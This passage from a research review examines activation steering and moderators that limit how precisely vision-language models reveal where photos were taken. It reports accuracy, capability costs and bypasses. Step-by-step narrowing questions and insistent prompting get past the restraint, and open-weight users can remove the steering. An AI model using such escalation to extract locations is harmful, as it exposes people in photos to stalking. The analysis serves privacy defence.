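5. As the model writes its answer, add the push for the chosen level to its activations at every token, multiplied by a fixed strength. If the chosen level is B, add nothing.

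The score in step 3 is:

*u* = (*h* − *h̄*) · *a*

Here *h* is the photo's list of activations, *h̄* is the average of these lists over all the training photos, and *a* is the axis. For Qwen3.5-4B, one of the models, the cut points are about 0.37 and 0.06. A photo that scores 0.50 goes to level A, one that scores 0.20 goes to level B, and one that scores −0.10 goes to level C.

None of this changes the model's parameters. The table shows results on 243 test photos before and after steering, in percentages. The last column gives the share of level A photos for which the model still named a country or something more specific.

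| Model | Right level | Too much | Too little | Level A photos disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 39.9 → 54.1 | 23.0 → 16.9 | 37.0 → 28.9 | 54.1 → 33.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 47.3 → 58.5 | 43.6 → 30.7 | 9.1 → 10.8 | 82.7 → 54.2 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 38.7 → 54.3 | 40.7 → 28.0 | 20.6 → 17.7 | 83.7 → 53.1 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 33.0 → 54.1 | 26.2 → 18.8 | 40.8 → 27.1 | 61.7 → 33.7 |

Steering improved accuracy on all four models and reduced both kinds of error on three of them, which is better than making a model more cautious about every photo. It is far from reliable protection, though, because the models still gave a country or a more precise location for between a third and a half of the most sensitive photos.

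The method is weakest at level B, the level that matters most here, where a model should name the country or city but not the street. The method adds no push at that level. When Chen and colleagues ran a version that always received the correct level, Qwen3.5-4B still disclosed too much for 25.7% of photos. Subtracting the level A cases suggests that it gave an exact location for about half of the 49 photos at level B. The method mostly teaches a model when to decline and when to be specific, so it is only an indirect test of whether a developer can restrict precise answers and keep regional ones.

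Accuracy was also modest on a second benchmark, DoxBench. It rose for every model after Chen and colleagues recalculated the axis and the pushes from DoxBench photos, but the best model reached only 44.0%, below the 64% it would have scored by declining every time.

### What steering costs on other tasks

To measure the capability cost, Chen and colleagues left the steering on while testing the models on three general benchmarks. VQAv2 covers the contents of everyday photos, TextVQA covers text visible in a picture, and MMMU covers academic subjects. The loss was under three percentage points in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was InstructBLIP, which lost 4.29 points on MMMU.

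The TextVQA result is the most relevant to geolocation, because reading signs is one of the abilities that removing regional inference would put at risk. No model lost three points or more on this benchmark, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B gained slightly.

Fine-tuning, the main alternative, trains the model on example answers at the right level. It matched the annotators more often than steering did on two models, reaching 64.2% on Qwen3.5-4B and 60.5% on Llama. But it lowered InstructBLIP's VQAv2 score to 43.85%, compared with 74.95% under steering and 75.60% with no intervention.

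That collapse is not typical of the four models. Fine-tuning slightly raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's VQAv2 score and raised Llama's by nearly six points. InstructBLIP, a model from 2023, seems unusually fragile. Adding a written privacy policy to its instructions cut its VQAv2 score to 8.55%, while the same policy changed the other models' scores by less than three points. The evidence that steering harms general capability less than fine-tuning does is much weaker for newer models than for InstructBLIP.

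The tests were also small, with 200 questions each for VQAv2 and TextVQA and 210 for MMMU. A three-point loss on 200 questions means about six fewer correct answers. For a score near 80%, the margin of error on a single result is about 5.5 points, although comparing the same questions before and after steering narrows it. The tests could detect a collapse like InstructBLIP's but could easily miss a loss of a point or two.

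Steering did little damage to general visual question answering in four models with 3 to 11 billion parameters. The experiments did not test regional inference, so a steered model might read a sign correctly and still become worse at naming the country when the user has a good reason to ask. They also did not test landmark naming, directions or news verification as separate tasks.

The probe results are also not evidence about how models store places. The probe predicts how much a model *should* disclose, which depends on things like faces, children and protests, and it could do this even for a photo the model cannot locate. The ordered levels reflect privacy norms rather than a coarse-to-fine map, and they are compatible with all three positions on separability.

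### Objections to withholding

The most obvious objection is that the knowledge remains in the model, so a determined user may be able to extract it. Some of Yang and colleagues' results support this. For photos whose owners apparently had not meant to share the location, o3 gave an exact location 34.7% of the time when asked a plain question, and 97.2% of the time when the questions moved step by step from the country to smaller areas.

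Steering has the same weakness. When Chen and colleagues kept asking for more detail, steered Qwen2.5-VL-3B disclosed too much for 56.4% of photos, compared with 30.9% for the unmodified model under the same pressure. A likely reason is that the activations reflect the wording of the request as well as the photo, so insistent wording can shift a sensitive photo to level C, where the method pushes the model to give more detail. Recalculating the axis with insistent prompts included reduced the steered model's rate to 33.3%, but only for known kinds of pressure.

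A model's own restraint is a poor defence on its own, but removing the knowledge wouldn't necessarily work better, since people can often recover knowledge that a model seems to have unlearned. A separate moderator is harder to bypass than the model's restraint, because it checks the reply however the user obtained it.

Another objection is that a coarse answer can still help someone who has other ways of searching, especially if the country is small. Naming Belgium supplies about 12 of the 25.5 bits needed for a street-level answer, while naming Russia supplies about three. Monaco covers about two square kilometres, so naming it is nearly a street-level answer. A sensible policy would set the permitted detail by area or population rather than by country.

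Mendes and colleagues tested a simple version of this attack. They took conversations in which the moderator was supposed to let through only the country, and gave everything revealed to a geocoding service, which turns place names into coordinates. With the best moderator, this located 2% of photos within 5 km and 3% within 20 km. Most of these were probably moderation failures, because a country name alone gives little information about where in the country a photo was taken. Mendes and colleagues warn that even these rates might be too high for a social media platform facing large-scale automated phishing.

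A coarse answer may be worth more to an AI agent that can explore Street View. *GeoAgent* (Roy, 2026) tested VLMs that could move around at 1,200 locations and found that they rarely corrected a wrong first guess. Getting the correct country from another source could help an agent avoid that mistake. But getting from the country to the street is still hard. *GeoGuesser Bench* (2026) tested 23 models as agents and found that they did worse than human experts and failed mainly at working out where to go.

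Someone who already knows the target's country, as a stalker usually does, gains little from a coarse answer.

Withholding offers much less protection with open-weight models. Chen and colleagues' steering is applied while the model is running, so anyone who runs a copy can leave it out, along with any separate moderator. This matters because these models can already locate photos precisely. In Grainge and colleagues' tests, the best of them, Qwen-2.5-72B, placed 36% of photos resembling social media posts within 1 km. Removal has a clear advantage in principle because the change would be in the model's parameters, although users could try to reverse it with further training. When a model is available only through a company's service, the company controls both the steering and the moderator, so users can't leave them out.

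Finally, naming even the country can endanger someone in hiding. Yang and colleagues' annotators wanted the country withheld for about 40% of the photos in a collection chosen to be sensitive. Their labels are judgements about privacy rather than measurements of harm, and some are probably overcautious, but they do show that a fixed limit at the country level would fail some of the people most at risk. A model that withholds answers can decline to name even the country for particular photos, though this would lead to more unhelpful refusals. Removing the model's precise knowledge would not solve this problem, because the model could still name the country.
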